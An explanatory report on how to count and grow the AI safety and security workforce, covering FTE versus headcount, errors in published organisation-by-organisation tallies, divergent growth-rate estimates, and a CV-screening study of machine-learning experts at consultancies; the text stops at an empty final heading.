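# Measuring and expanding the workforce that secures and aligns AI systems

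## Whom to count, and what the count is for

The AI safety and security workforce consists of the people who work to stop AI systems from causing harm and to stop outsiders from stealing or tampering with them. They work under many job titles in AI companies, universities, charities, small research institutes and government bodies, and there is no agreed count of them. A 2025 estimate put the field at about 1,100 full-time workers, but defining the field differently could produce a much smaller or much larger number from the same evidence.

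The technical part of the work has two fields. Technical AI safety is research and engineering that aims to make AI systems behave as intended and to detect when they do not. AI security protects AI systems, their trained weights and the infrastructure they run on from theft, tampering and attack. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model.

### The kinds of work

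Alignment researchers try to make a model do what its developers and users want. Much of this work happens after the model's main training. People, or sometimes another model, compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, and an algorithm then adjusts the model to give answers more like those preferred. This works only if the judge can tell a good answer from a bad one, so some researchers look for ways to supervise a model that knows more than its supervisor. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes one proposal, debate, in which an AI system defends its answer against challenges from another system, usually a copy of itself. A person who could not have checked the answer alone then judges which side won.

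Interpretability researchers study the computations inside a model because good behaviour in a test is weak evidence if the model might behave differently outside it. Evaluation researchers build and run the tests. For instance, they check whether a chatbot will give instructions for making a dangerous chemical, and some pose as malicious users and try to get the model to do so.

Security engineers control who can access the model weights, harden the servers and the training software, and watch for intruders and for employees who misuse their access. Much of this is ordinary cybersecurity, although the weights are unusually valuable.

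Policy and standards staff write rules and technical standards, and check whether companies follow them. NIST, the US standards agency, says on its careers page that its AI testing centre includes software engineers, research scientists, experts in cybersecurity and biological security, and measurement specialists. The European counterpart is the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act. From August 2026, according to Christoph's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026), its examiners can demand documents from the developers of the most powerful models, evaluate the models, with access to source code where they need it, and order a developer to fix or withdraw a model.

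The workforce also includes the people who make the rest of the work possible. Managers choose projects and supervise junior staff. Operations staff hire, run the payroll and sign the contracts for offices and computing. Grantmakers decide which projects a foundation will fund, and a team that no grantmaker has had time to assess may never start.

### Heads, hours and posts

A headcount is the number of people who do a kind of work, regardless of how many hours each person works. A full-time equivalent, or FTE, is a unit of labour equal to one person working full time. Two people who each work half time add two to the headcount but make up one FTE.

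Statisticians who count researchers have used both measures for a long time, and their rules are in the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, the international handbook for research statistics. The OECD defines a person's FTE as the hours actually spent on research in a year divided by the hours that people conventionally work in a year. For a whole team the sum is

FTE = F + H / S

where F is the number of people who do the work full time, H is the total hours that everyone else gives to it, and S is the standard working year of a full-timer. Three full-time researchers and a colleague who gives 640 hours out of a standard 1,600 make 3 + 640/1,600, or 3.4 FTE, from a headcount of four. Nobody can count for more than one FTE, whatever hours they keep, so a total in FTE never exceeds the same total in heads.

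The stock is the number of people in the field on one date, and flows are the numbers who enter and leave over a period. The two are easily confused. In the last days of July 2026, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the AI Office was expanding by 38 people who would monitor AI companies, which is a flow. At about the same time, Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reported that the office's two enforcement units had 71 people in total, which is a stock, and that the Commission expected about 40 more positions to open during 2027. If the 38 people were to fill those positions, which seems likely because the numbers are close, they had not yet been hired, and adding 38 to 71 would overstate the staff at that date.

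The same two units serve to separate three words that people often use as if they meant the same.

- Need is a judgement of how many people a task requires. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, argued that the compliance and safety units should have at least 200 staff, as Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* records.
- A vacancy is a funded post that an employer is trying to fill now. A contract post that the Commission has advertised and could fill today is a vacancy; one that opens next year is a plan.
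- A shortage, in economics, is a state in which employers want more workers at the going wage than are willing to work at it. If every regulator and company offered the market rate for model evaluators and some still could not find any, evaluators would be in shortage.

Subtracting the existing 71 from Voss's 200 gives a workforce gap of 129, about three times the number of posts the Commission planned to open. A workforce gap is the number of workers somebody considers necessary minus the number available. Slow hiring at the AI Office does not prove a shortage either. Transformer found the office advertising salaries between $55,000 and $120,000, while technical staff at the top AI companies can earn seven figures. An employer who pays that far below the going rate will have trouble recruiting even when there are plenty of workers.

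### Four choices that come before any count

Every count needs an inclusion rule, a stated test for whether a person or an organisation belongs in it. Suppose a university computer scientist spends 40 per cent of her week on robustness, the study of whether a model still behaves properly when its inputs change or when an attacker manipulates them. She spends the rest on teaching and on machine learning research unrelated to safety. Whether she is counted depends on the rule.

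**Organisations or work.** The easiest way to count is to list the organisations that describe themselves as doing AI safety and add up their staff. The robustness researcher's university is not on such a list, so she is not counted. If the list included her research group, she might be counted as one whole person, along with all her doctoral students. The alternative is to count everyone who does the work, whoever employs them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, did this for a related group, the people who build AI systems. It defined the group as roles that need specialised knowledge and contribute directly to technical development, then looked for those roles in job postings. This approach can find the robustness researcher, but it needs information about what people do in their jobs, which is much harder to get than a staff page.

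The list method can also count too many people. The European Commission's *European AI Office* page gives a staff of more than 125 across six units. One is the AI Safety unit, but others work on robotics, health and AI for social good, so listing the whole office as a safety organisation counts their staff too.

**Full-time or part-time.** A university researcher who spends 40% of a full-time year on robustness is left out if only full-time safety workers count. Otherwise she adds 1 to a headcount and 0.4 to an FTE total. The OECD advises that statisticians should normally leave out of both measures anyone who works less than a tenth of a working year, about 20 days, and she is above that floor. If she had started robustness work only in July, she would be 0.2 FTE for that year, and a headcount would miss her on 30 June but include her on 31 December. If she also did some evaluation work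 for an AI company, and the university and the company each reported her, the headcount would include her twice. The OECD treats such a total as a sum of jobs.

**Researchers only, or support staff too.** Eurostat (2026), the EU's statistical office, follows the OECD in including people who provide direct services to research, such as managers, technicians and clerical staff, and excluding those who provide indirect ones, such as canteen, maintenance and security staff. "Security" presumably meant guards, but applied literally to AI, the rule would exclude the engineers who protect a model's weights. Including support staff can greatly increase a total. According to Transformer, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had around 250 employees in August 2025, of whom about 90 were technical. An estimate of how much testing the institute can do should start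 from the 90, while an estimate of the staff needed to run such an institute should use the 250.

Even specialists disagree about which harms AI safety covers. Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend a broad definition, on which a research project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI, including bias, privacy violations and misinformation. They also show that people in the field, many of whom would accept that definition, often talk and act as though safety concerned only catastrophic risks from future systems. If the imaginary researcher makes image recognition harder to fool, for use in cars, she counts under the broad definition but not in a count limited to misalignment, the danger that a system pursues goals its makers did not intend. If she instead makes chatbots harder to trick into giving weapons advice, she is protecting against misuse, so she counts only if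 the rule covers misuse. If she does the same mathematics only to improve a model's accuracy, she doesn't count even under the broad definition, which depends on her aim. A misalignment-only count also leaves out all security engineers. Official counts of cybersecurity workers, which are much older, also vary widely with the definition.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the narrow boundary is arbitrary and harms the field. They may be right about which researchers should share conferences and funding, but that does not make the broad count better for every purpose. A funder worried about loss of control over advanced systems learns little from a total dominated by work on privacy.

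A hundred people like her count as zero, 40 or 100 members of the field, depending on which of these rules is used.

### What rests on the number

Some uses of a count are rhetorical. In a newspaper column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) used a rough estimate of company staffing to argue that the people focused on making AI safe "might fit on a single transatlantic flight". A rough number may be enough for that purpose. Other people have to commit money or years of their lives based on a count, and for them the direction of the error matters as much as its size.

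The count matters most plainly to a funder deciding how much to give to training. Suppose the funder wants a field of 1,000 FTE and the true stock is 800. A list of safety organisations that misses the university researchers might show 500. The funder then pays to train 500 people when 200 would do, and many of them find no job afterwards. Another funder, who mistakes a headcount of 950 for FTE, trains 50 and ends up 150 short. (Both calculations ignore people who leave.) A funder who undercounts may also overlook a cheaper way to expand the field. Paying for the robustness researcher to teach less, so that she could spend 80 per cent of her week on safety, would add 0.4 FTE without training anyone.

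Regulators have to plan how many examiners to hire, and the number depends on which current staff they count. Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended that the EU have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose AI models by 2030, as Christoph reports. In 2026 the Commission told the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives 36 for the unit that would use the new powers, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), relaying the *New York Times*, gives about 40 for the safety unit. The difference between 36 and 40 may be a matter of dates, but the choice between 40 and 140 greatly changes the hiring plan. An official who started from the whole office would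 plan for about 20 more people, one who started from the two enforcement units, with their 71 staff, would plan for about 90, and one who started from the safety unit alone would plan for 120. Hiring too few could leave the office able to demand documents from every developer but without enough people to read them. Hiring too many would spend its budget on examiners it has no work for and take them from research teams that did.

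People choosing a career also use these numbers, usually without seeing the inclusion rule. A student who believes that only a few hundred people work on AI safety may conclude that one more would make a great difference and turn down a more suitable job to join them, unaware that the field already has many part-time and unlisted workers. Another who sees a large headcount may decide the field is full and go elsewhere, although most of the people counted work in it only a day or two a week. Even an accurate count of current workers would not tell either student whether a job is open, and a small field can have very few vacancies.

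## Counting safety staff organisation by organisation

The estimate of about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025 comes from Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which updates his 2022 count. It uses the most common method, listing organisations and their staff. McAleese published his tables row by row, so readers who doubt the total can point to specific rows that look wrong, as several have done.

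### From a list to a total

The method is to find the organisations, estimate the FTEs at each one, add up the estimates, and fit a curve to the yearly totals to get a growth rate.

To find organisations, McAleese used Gemini Deep Research, a Google AI tool that searches the web and writes up the results, and then visited their websites himself. Ryan Kidd of MATS, a programme that trains new safety researchers, also shared data with him. McAleese kept two lists. The technical list covers alignment, interpretability, evaluations and a little AI security, and includes work on both misalignment and misuse. The other covers policy, governance and advocacy.

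For the second step, McAleese looked at each organisation's team page, LinkedIn, and the research it had produced and who was associated with it, then entered what he called "an intuitive guess". For the big AI companies, he relied on research agendas and publications and tried to count only the teams that work full-time on technical safety or interpretability. This gave 40 FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. He acknowledged that this rule could miss a lot of labour if a company has many people who work on safety some of the time.

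The technical list he first published in September 2025 had 70 organisations with 645 FTEs, 620 of them at organisations that were still active. The non-technical list had 45 organisations with 489 FTEs. That makes roughly 600 technical and 500 non-technical workers, up from 300 and 100 in his 2022 count. He has since made small corrections, and the lists now have 629 technical FTEs, 604 of them at active organisations, and 500 non-technical FTEs at 49 organisations. The rounded total is still 1,100.

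### Auditing the technical table

The technical column, as first published, adds up to 649 FTEs, but the table gives the total as 645. Three of the listed groups, with a combined 25 FTEs, had closed, so the active total should have been 624.

Apart Research, a safety organisation that runs hackathons, appeared twice in McAleese's table, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40. A reader asked whether one row was for the core team and the other for volunteers. McAleese replied that it was a mistake and replaced both rows with a single row of 30 FTEs. With that correction, he now gives an active total of 604.

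A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at Berkeley, told McAleese that his figure of 10 FTEs for the centre was a major undercount. The member's own estimate was 18 technical FTEs, which allows for the fact that the centre's website lists some people who don't work on safety. McAleese's 2022 count had put CHAI at 25. The last row to change is OpenAI's, where McAleese has 15 FTEs and press reports in 2026 gave a figure of about 200.

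| Technical FTEs at active organisations | Total |
|---|---|
| As first published | 620 |
| With the column added correctly | 624 |
| With one row of 30 for Apart Research instead of 10 and 40 | 604 |
| With 18 at CHAI instead of 10 | 612 |
| With about 200 at OpenAI instead of 15 | 797 |

Redefining who counts as safety staff at one company shifts the total by 185, whereas correcting the mistakes that can be settled by checking the arithmetic or asking the staff changes the final total by eight.

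The figure of 200 safety staff at OpenAI is somewhat doubtful. It appears in Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a small news site's summary of Olson's March 2026 newspaper column. According to Mentat, Olson's rough estimate was that 373 people work full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 per cent of their combined staff of more than 11,000. She did not disclose how she counted or define a safety role, so the total might include any of alignment research, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its flaws), policy work, and trust and safety, which deals with users who abuse a product. Mentat gives the 200 at OpenAI, and two or three people at xAI, as reported numbers, and does not make clear whether they are Olson's own.

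Some of the gap may be real growth, since the two counts were six months apart and OpenAI was hiring fast. But going from 15 safety staff to 200 in that time would take an extraordinary rate of hiring, so most of the difference must come from how each count defines safety staff. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) used a narrow definition in August 2024, when it reported a former researcher's claim that nearly half of the company's AGI safety staff had left. AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can do. A company can lose half of that group while its trust and safety department grows, so a reader who sees only one of the two numbers will misjudge the other.

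McAleese's table lists 85 technical FTEs for the four companies in Olson's count and omits xAI. Replacing the 85 with Olson's 373 and keeping the correction for CHAI would bring the total to 900. If the 373 includes the 200 at OpenAI, about 170 people remain for the other three companies, compared with McAleese's 70, so OpenAI accounts for only part of the difference. Another reader thought that Google DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40 people.

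McAleese's 2022 count gave a range for each organisation. For OpenAI, the estimate was 20 and the range was 5 to 50, which was meant to have a 95 per cent chance of containing the true figure for 2022. The reported 200 is four times the top of that range. Such a range reflects uncertainty about how many people meet one rule for who counts as safety staff, but it doesn't allow for someone else using a different rule. The 2025 table has no ranges.

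### Government institutes

The rows for public bodies have the same problem, though they should be the easiest to check because these bodies tend to say how many people they employ. McAleese gives the UK's AI Security Institute 50 technical and 25 non-technical FTEs. Transformer's figures for the month before were about 250 employees, 90 of them technical. Using Transformer's technical figure would add 40 to the table, and counting all employees would add about 175 to the two lists together, nearly as much as the change at OpenAI.

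He enters 50 FTEs for the EU's AI Office, all non-technical. That is much closer to the roughly 40 people in its AI safety unit than to the 140 in the whole office, so he seems to have cut the count to roughly the people who work on safety, as his rule requires. He seems to have cut further than that in the British case.

The American body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), NIST's testing centre. McAleese counts 10 FTEs there as governance staff, though most of the jobs NIST describes there are technical. Counting them as technical staff would not change the overall total, but it would raise the figure most people quote for the number of safety researchers.

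### Who is missing, and who should not be there

The CHAI member who corrected his own centre's row also argued, more fundamentally, that McAleese had presented a count of people at AI safety organisations as the size of the field. He considered the count useful, but said that much safety work happens in places that do not call themselves AI safety organisations. He knew this was true of universities, where he works, and expected it to be true elsewhere. He accepted that some employees of safety organisations do other work, but thought the count missed more people than it wrongly included.

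McAleese agreed, and said his table left out people who split their time between ordinary language model work and safety research. The critic replied that part-timers were only part of the problem, because some people work almost entirely on safety and still do not use the safety label.

The 2022 count partly covered researchers outside the listed organisations with a row called "Other". McAleese made it by going through the authors on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, and picking out those who did not work for any organisation on his list. He counted 80, or 29 per cent of the 277 technical researchers in the total. The 2025 table has no such row, although it lists two researchers by name. In reply to the critic, McAleese said that he might add an "other" category again.

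The critic also said that many Chinese groups were missing, including some that do call themselves AI safety groups. The technical table has one plainly Chinese group, Yaodong Yang's at Peking University, which accounts for 10 of the 604 FTEs. McAleese replied that he had tried to find as many organisations as possible and asked readers to send him the names of others. An English search for organisations that describe themselves in the vocabulary of Western AI safety is likely to miss Chinese groups.

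Overcounts are mostly on the non-technical list, which includes many institutes with broad interests. The table gives the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, in Cambridge, 25 FTEs. A member of its staff said the centre covers a wide range of AI ethics and humanities research, and guessed that perhaps a quarter of the 25, or about six people, worked on the governance of very advanced AI. He expected the same to be true of other broad organisations, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute, which is listed with 15. McAleese said he had tried to guess the relevant fraction at each organisation and may have set it too high. The staff member also asked why the non-technical list included Google DeepMind but not Anthropic, and McAleese promised to include more of the leading companies.

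The division between technical and non-technical work is also rough. MATS, the office and events space Constellation, and the London Initiative for AI Safety, another shared workspace with training programmes, have 48 FTEs between them on the technical list. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a 2026 guide from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, treats all three as examples of fieldbuilding, meaning the recruitment, training and support of other people who do the research. A count limited to researchers would leave them out. The table also has very little on AI security. It lists five organisations under that heading, with 21 FTEs, and omits the engineers who guard the models inside the large companies.

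### Other totals for the same field

The Leverhulme correction removes about 19 FTEs, while the academic gap could be hundreds. *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (Hilton, 2023) gives some idea of the gap's size. Benjamin Hilton, then at 80,000 Hours, used three methods to estimate the number of FTEs working directly to prevent an AI catastrophe on the scale of human extinction.

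One estimate counted people organisation by organisation, using AI Watch, a database of people and groups in the field. It gave a mean of 196 technical FTEs. A second used McAleese's 2022 list, with small changes to the categories, and gave 267. For the third, Hilton adapted earlier work by Gavin Leech that includes the share of academic computer science relevant to the problem. The mean was 580, with a 90 per cent interval from 125 to 1,848. The method that tries to include academics who don't label their work as AI safety thus gave two to three times as many people as the two that start from lists.

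Hilton combined the three by taking their geometric mean, the cube root of their product:

(196 × 267 × 580)^(1/3) ≈ 312

An ordinary average would have been 348. The geometric mean gives less weight to a single high value, which makes sense if an estimate is as likely to be double the true figure as half of it. The same method gives 107 for governance and strategy, and Hilton rounded the total to 400, with a 90 per cent interval from 200 to 1,000. He estimated that about 800 more people worked in supporting roles, but he was very unsure of this figure, with an interval from 2 to 2,357.

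Until 19 December 2022, 80,000 Hours put the total at 300. Hilton said that the change to 400 came from better estimation and did not mean that the field had grown. Anyone who compared the two numbers without this explanation would wrongly conclude that the field had suddenly grown by a third.

More recent figures from the same organisation are much higher and much vaguer. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* (February 2026) said McAleese's figure of 1,100 may be an undercount because it includes only organisations that brand themselves as working on AI safety. It put the real number at "a few thousand people" focusing on the most important risks from advanced AI. 80,000 Hours' *Loss of control* adds that not all of them work on the danger of AI systems that seek power for themselves. Both articles argue that the field is small by comparing this number with the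 3,000 to 4,000 employees of the Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity. Neither gives a calculation, perhaps because the argument would hold even if the estimate were far off.

Some independent evidence supports a number in the thousands. The fieldbuilding guide reports that nearly 1,000 former students of BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, now have full-time jobs in the field. If the whole field had only 1,100 people, BlueDot's alumni would make up about 90% of it, and hardly anyone would have entered through a doctorate, a company or a government, which is very hard to believe. Either BlueDot defines an AI safety job more loosely than McAleese does, or the field is a good deal larger than his list, and probably both are true. The 1,100 figure is therefore best read as a count of staff at organisations that identify themselves with AI safety, and as an underestimate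 of everyone who does the work.

### Growth rates depend on the method too

The last of McAleese's four steps turns the list into a growth rate. He found that an exponential curve fitted the technical totals best. Such a curve has the form

N(t) = N₀ × (1 + g)^t

where N₀ is the number of FTEs in the starting year, t is the number of years since then and g is the growth per year. Fitting the curve means choosing N₀ and g so that it runs as close as possible to the total for each year. For technical FTEs from 2010 to 2025, McAleese got a g of 21 per cent. For the number of organisations it was 24 per cent.

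Other routes through the same evidence lead to other rates.

| Comparison | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Curve in McAleese's 2025 count, technical FTEs | 21% |
| Curve in McAleese's 2022 count, technical researchers | 28% |
| His two technical totals, 300 in 2022 and 620 in 2025 | 27% |
| The same, without the 80 "Other" researchers of 2022 and with the corrected 2025 total | 40% |
| 80,000 Hours: a few dozen people in 2017, over a thousand in 2025, technical and non-technical | 54% |

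The 21 and 28 per cent growth rates differ largely because McAleese had no staff figures for most earlier years and estimated them differently each time. In 2025 he assumed that every organisation had always had its present size. Google DeepMind began in 2010 and has 30 safety FTEs in the table, so the curve shows it with 30 in 2010. In 2022 he had assumed that each organisation started with almost nobody and grew linearly to its current size, which makes the early numbers smaller and the curve steeper.

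The assumption that each organisation had its 2025 headcount in every earlier year is plainly wrong for the early years. McAleese acknowledged this when a reader who had been around in 2015 objected to his figure of about 50 FTEs for that year, saying they would have guessed 30 at most. The assumption also means that all growth in the curve comes from new organisations, not from existing ones taking on more staff.

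Correcting OpenAI's safety staff from 15 to 200 adds 185 people to every year from 2016 onwards, because the table dates the company from 2016. Before the correction, the organisations that existed in 2016 add up to 108 FTEs, and growth from there to 604 in 2025 is 21 per cent a year, the same as the fitted curve. After the correction, the field grows from 293 to 789, which is only 12 per cent a year. But if the 2025 total is compared with the 2022 count of 300, the correction raises annual growth from 26 per cent to 38 per cent. Neither change measures how fast OpenAI's safety staff grew.

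McAleese tested his old curve against the new total. It had predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025, but he counted 620, so the prediction was 22 per cent too low (20 per cent after the corrections). This is probably because the curve started too low, not because growth sped up. Working back from 484 at 28 per cent a year gives about 231 for 2022, well below the 300 he counted that year. Starting from 300 at the same growth rate would have given 629 for 2025, close to the 620 he counted.

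Another reader noticed that the estimate for 2016 had risen from fewer than 50 technical researchers in the 2022 count to more than 100 in the 2025 count. The changed assumption about group size explains much of this increase. Five groups in the 2025 table date from 2016, and they contribute 52 FTEs to that year because each is counted at its present size. Under the 2022 assumption they would have contributed about five. The reader instead supposed that McAleese was discovering people who had been working for years, and calculated that, if this continued, the present total must be 50 to 100 per cent too low.

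Some groups were added to the list late, which distorts a comparison of the 2022 and 2025 totals. Eleven groups in the 2025 table, with 94 FTEs, began before 2022 by McAleese's dates but have no row in the 2022 table. They include MATS and Stanford's Center for AI Safety, with 20 FTEs each. Some of their staff may have been among the 80 people under "Other" in 2022, but any who were already working there but were not counted inflate the apparent growth. However, dropping "Other" from the 2025 count hides growth, so the growth rate rises from 27 to 40 per cent when "Other" is left out of both counts.

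The non-technical list is worse. It grew from 100 to 500 in three years, or 71 per cent a year, while McAleese's fitted line gives about 30 per cent. Part of the rise is real, because the AI Office, the AI Security Institute and CAISI did not exist in 2022 and account for 85 of the 500. Another part is an artefact of how McAleese counted the Leverhulme Centre, which he cut to 4 FTEs in his 2022 count after readers objected but listed at 25 in 2025.

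New organisations are the firmest evidence of growth on the technical side as well. Those that began in 2023 or later have 243 of the 604 FTEs, including 50 at the AI Security Institute, 31 at METR, which tests what advanced models can do, and 29 at the interpretability company Goodfire. If every older group had stayed the same size, the field would have grown by 16 per cent a year from 386 FTEs in 2022, including groups that have since closed. The true rate is probably higher, because Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been expanding, but it is unclear by how much because nobody outside the companies has counted their staff under the same rule in two different years.

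## Counting people from CVs, papers and job adverts

A list of organisations leaves out everyone whose employer does not call itself an AI safety organisation, and it relies on guesswork for teams inside large companies. LinkedIn profiles, papers and job adverts cover people whatever their employer calls itself. But these records are hard to turn into a headcount, because people exaggerate on CVs, a paper usually has several authors, and one advert may lead to ten hires or none.

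### Searching three million CVs

The largest search of this kind was for people who could do technical AI safety work, whether or not they do it now. *How much technical talent is there?* (Schons, Bermejo and colleagues, 2026) estimated how many strong machine learning researchers work at IT consultancies, which build software and data systems for other companies. A funder could hire these researchers on contract, without waiting for anyone to finish a doctorate.

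In the summer of 2025 they gathered names of firms from their own contacts, web searches, the business database Crunchbase and the affiliations listed on research papers. They screened 2,121 organisations and kept 403 that seemed to offer machine learning consulting. According to LinkedIn, these firms had 3.27 million employees in total.

They define an expert as someone who can build and train a language model like OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) from scratch, turn the description of a method into working code, and find out why a model misbehaves. Two people independently rated 585 LinkedIn CVs against this definition, which gave 153 experts and 432 others. The CVs came from consultancies, small alignment organisations, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The alignment organisations and the three AI companies were included to supply enough experts to test on.

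The 3.27 million CVs were too many to rate by hand, so Schons and colleagues tried automatic methods on the 585 and kept six. Three were keyword filters for LinkedIn's search. One required words that experts' CVs tend to contain, such as "interpretability" or "research scientist". Another excluded words that other people's CVs tend to contain, such as "customer" or "certificate", and the third did both. The other three were language models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4) that read each CV and accepted or rejected it.

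None of these was reliable alone. The filter with both word lists found only 46 of the 153 experts, though it wrongly accepted just 8 of the others. Gemini found 109 and wrongly accepted 74. (The published results credit the filter with only the required words with no experts at all. That cannot be right, because adding a second condition can only shorten a list.)

The six methods' mistakes overlap, so a simple vote among them would mislead. If one language model wrongly accepts a CV, the other two often will too, so their agreement adds less evidence than it seems to. Schons and colleagues used a probit model, which allows for this overlap. It treats each method's yes or no as depending on whether a hidden score passes a threshold, and it uses the rated CVs to estimate how closely the six scores move together. For any pattern of six answers, the model then gives the probability that an expert's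 CV would produce it and the probability that a non-expert's would.

Bayes' rule combines those two probabilities with a prior, the share of experts the researchers assumed a firm had before looking at its staff. The average prior was 10 per cent for firms with fewer than 100 employees, 5 per cent for firms with up to 1,000, 1 per cent for firms with up to 10,000, and 0.1 per cent for larger firms.

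The median estimate was 1,121 experts, with an 80 per cent interval of 252 to 3,165. Half of them work at the 360 firms with fewer than 1,000 employees, which together employ about 30,000 people, or 1 per cent of all staff. The 20 firms with 10,000 employees or more have nearly all the other staff but only 401 of the experts (interval 57 to 1,474).

The evidence is thinnest for the largest firms. The researchers ran language models on about 250,000 profiles, 8 per cent of the total. For most of the largest firms, they had only the number of employees who matched each keyword filter, so they generated artificial employee records that reproduced those numbers and ran the model on them. They halved the resulting estimates after comparing estimates from real and artificial records at firms where they had both.

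### A three-day test

To see whether good CVs meant good work, Schons and colleagues invited 97 companies to apply for a two-month safety project, including 57 that were not among the consultancies they had identified. Twenty applied, and eight took the three-day trial that preceded the project. Each had the equivalent of two full-time people to extend an existing research codebase with an unlearning method, which removes selected knowledge from a trained model. Two machine learning researchers scored each company's code and report, giving the most weight to technical correctness.

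Of the eight firms, three scored above 90 per cent and received a recommendation, two received a conditional one, and three received none. Their prices ranged from nothing to $350 an hour. That summer's AI agents all failed the same task, though today's agents are much stronger.

The trial proves that some consultancies can do hard technical work on safety, and Schons and colleagues claim no more than that. It does not show how many can. Only eight firms took part, so the result fits a true pass rate anywhere from about 31 to 86 per cent. They were also a selected group, because most of the original 97 firms did not apply and the researchers turned some away.

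Even the strong firms preferred an outsider, such as a senior alignment researcher, to set the direction of the work. The 1,121 are therefore possible recruits who would need supervision, and adding them to a count of the field would be a mistake.

### When experts are one in a thousand

The combined model found 79 per cent of the true members of the group among the rated CVs (its sensitivity) and correctly rejected 92.6 per cent of the non-members (its specificity). Overall, it classified about 89 per cent of the CVs correctly.

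Suppose a company has 100,000 employees, of whom 100 are experts. The test would correctly flag 79 of the experts and wrongly flag 7.4 per cent of the other 99,900 employees, or about 7,393 people. About 1 per cent of the 7,472 people flagged would be experts, whereas 79 per cent of those flagged among the rated CVs were experts. The share is lower because experts make up one in a thousand of the company's employees, compared with one in four of the rated CVs.

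There is a standard correction for this, which epidemiologists know as the Rogan-Gladen estimator. It ignores who the flagged people are and uses only how many there are. Let p be the true share of experts, q the share flagged, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. The flagged people are experts whom the test finds plus non-experts whom it wrongly accepts:

q = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives

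p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

In the example q is 0.0747, and the formula gives 0.0007 / 0.716, or 0.001. That is 100 experts in 100,000, the right answer.

But if we take the specificity as 0.92 instead of 0.926, the numerator becomes 0.0747 − 0.08 and the formula gives minus 744 experts. At that specificity, the test would flag 8,000 people in a company with no experts, more than the 7,472 it actually flagged. A specificity of 0.93 gives 655 experts, more than six times the estimate at 0.926, although the two specificities differ by less than half a percentage point.

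Nobody knows the specificity that precisely. The estimate of 0.926 comes from 432 non-experts, 32 of whom the test wrongly classed as experts, so the 95 per cent margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points either way. Across that range, the formula gives anything from a negative number to about 3,500 experts. Counting the 100 experts to within 50 either way with this method would require rating roughly two million CVs of non-experts.

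The specificity also depends on who the non-experts are. Gemini wrongly accepted 17 per cent of the non-experts in the rated set, some of whom worked at AI companies. At the shoe company Crocs, which has 5,500 staff, it accepted nobody, although an error rate of 17 per cent would have produced over 900 mistakes. It is much easier to tell that a warehouse manager does not build neural networks than that a data scientist does not. A giant consultancy employs many people of both kinds, so the estimate of 7,393 false alarms is probably too high, but the right number is unknown.

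One remedy is to use the test only to choose which CVs people read. They could read the 7,472 flagged CVs instead of all 100,000, find the 79 experts among them, and divide that count by the test's sensitivity to allow for the experts it missed. This still takes a lot of reading, but the estimate no longer depends on knowing the specificity.

### How the prior can decide the answer

Schons and colleagues used a prior instead, which keeps the estimate from going below zero but strongly influences the result. The table applies the sensitivity of 0.79 and the specificity of 0.926 to the average prior for each size of firm.

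| Employees at the firm | Assumed share of experts | Chance that a flagged person is an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 | 10% | 54% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 5% | 36% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 1% | 10% |
| More than 10,000 | 0.1% | 1% |

The full model does better because it uses all six answers instead of a single yes or no, so a person whom every method accepts gets a higher probability. But two people with identical CVs can still get very different probabilities because one works for a larger firm.

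For consultancies, the data did lower the estimates a long way, from a prior of 10 per cent experts to 2.6 per cent at small firms and from 5 per cent to 1.7 per cent at medium ones. The method's weakness is clearest where the researchers checked it on AI companies. They estimated that Anthropic had 9 machine learning researchers among 2,000 staff, with an interval from 1 to 26, but McAleese's list has 40 people at Anthropic on technical safety alone.

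At that size, Anthropic got a prior of 1 per cent, or 20 people. The language models read none of its CVs, so the estimate came from artificial records built on keyword counts, and the researchers halved it like the others. Halving the prior with no other information about Anthropic would have given 10 people, which is almost the published estimate.

Dropping the prior does not help much either. The filter with both word lists matched 76 people at Anthropic. With that filter's error rates, the Rogan-Gladen formula gives about 138 experts, which is at least more plausible than 9. The filter with only the exclusion list matched 140 people, for which the same formula gives minus 222 experts. The error rates came from a mixed set of rated CVs and evidently do not apply to a company like this one.

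Having language models read the CVs helps, but the resulting estimates are still unreliable. The three models accepted 397, 454 and 845 of OpenAI's 6,500 staff, yet the final estimate was 96. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, has fewer than a tenth as many staff but falls in the band with a prior of 5 per cent, and its estimate was 46. The estimate for Mila, a machine learning institute in Quebec, was zero, although nearly half of its 872 staff matched one of the keyword filters. Schons and colleagues call the low estimates for established AI companies implausible and attribute them to priors meant for consultancies and to the missing CV ratings.

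So the method cannot yet estimate how many researchers work at the companies that matter most for AI safety. It would need priors set for such companies, CV ratings for all of them, and probably a larger hand-rated sample of the kinds of staff who look like researchers but are not.

### From papers to people

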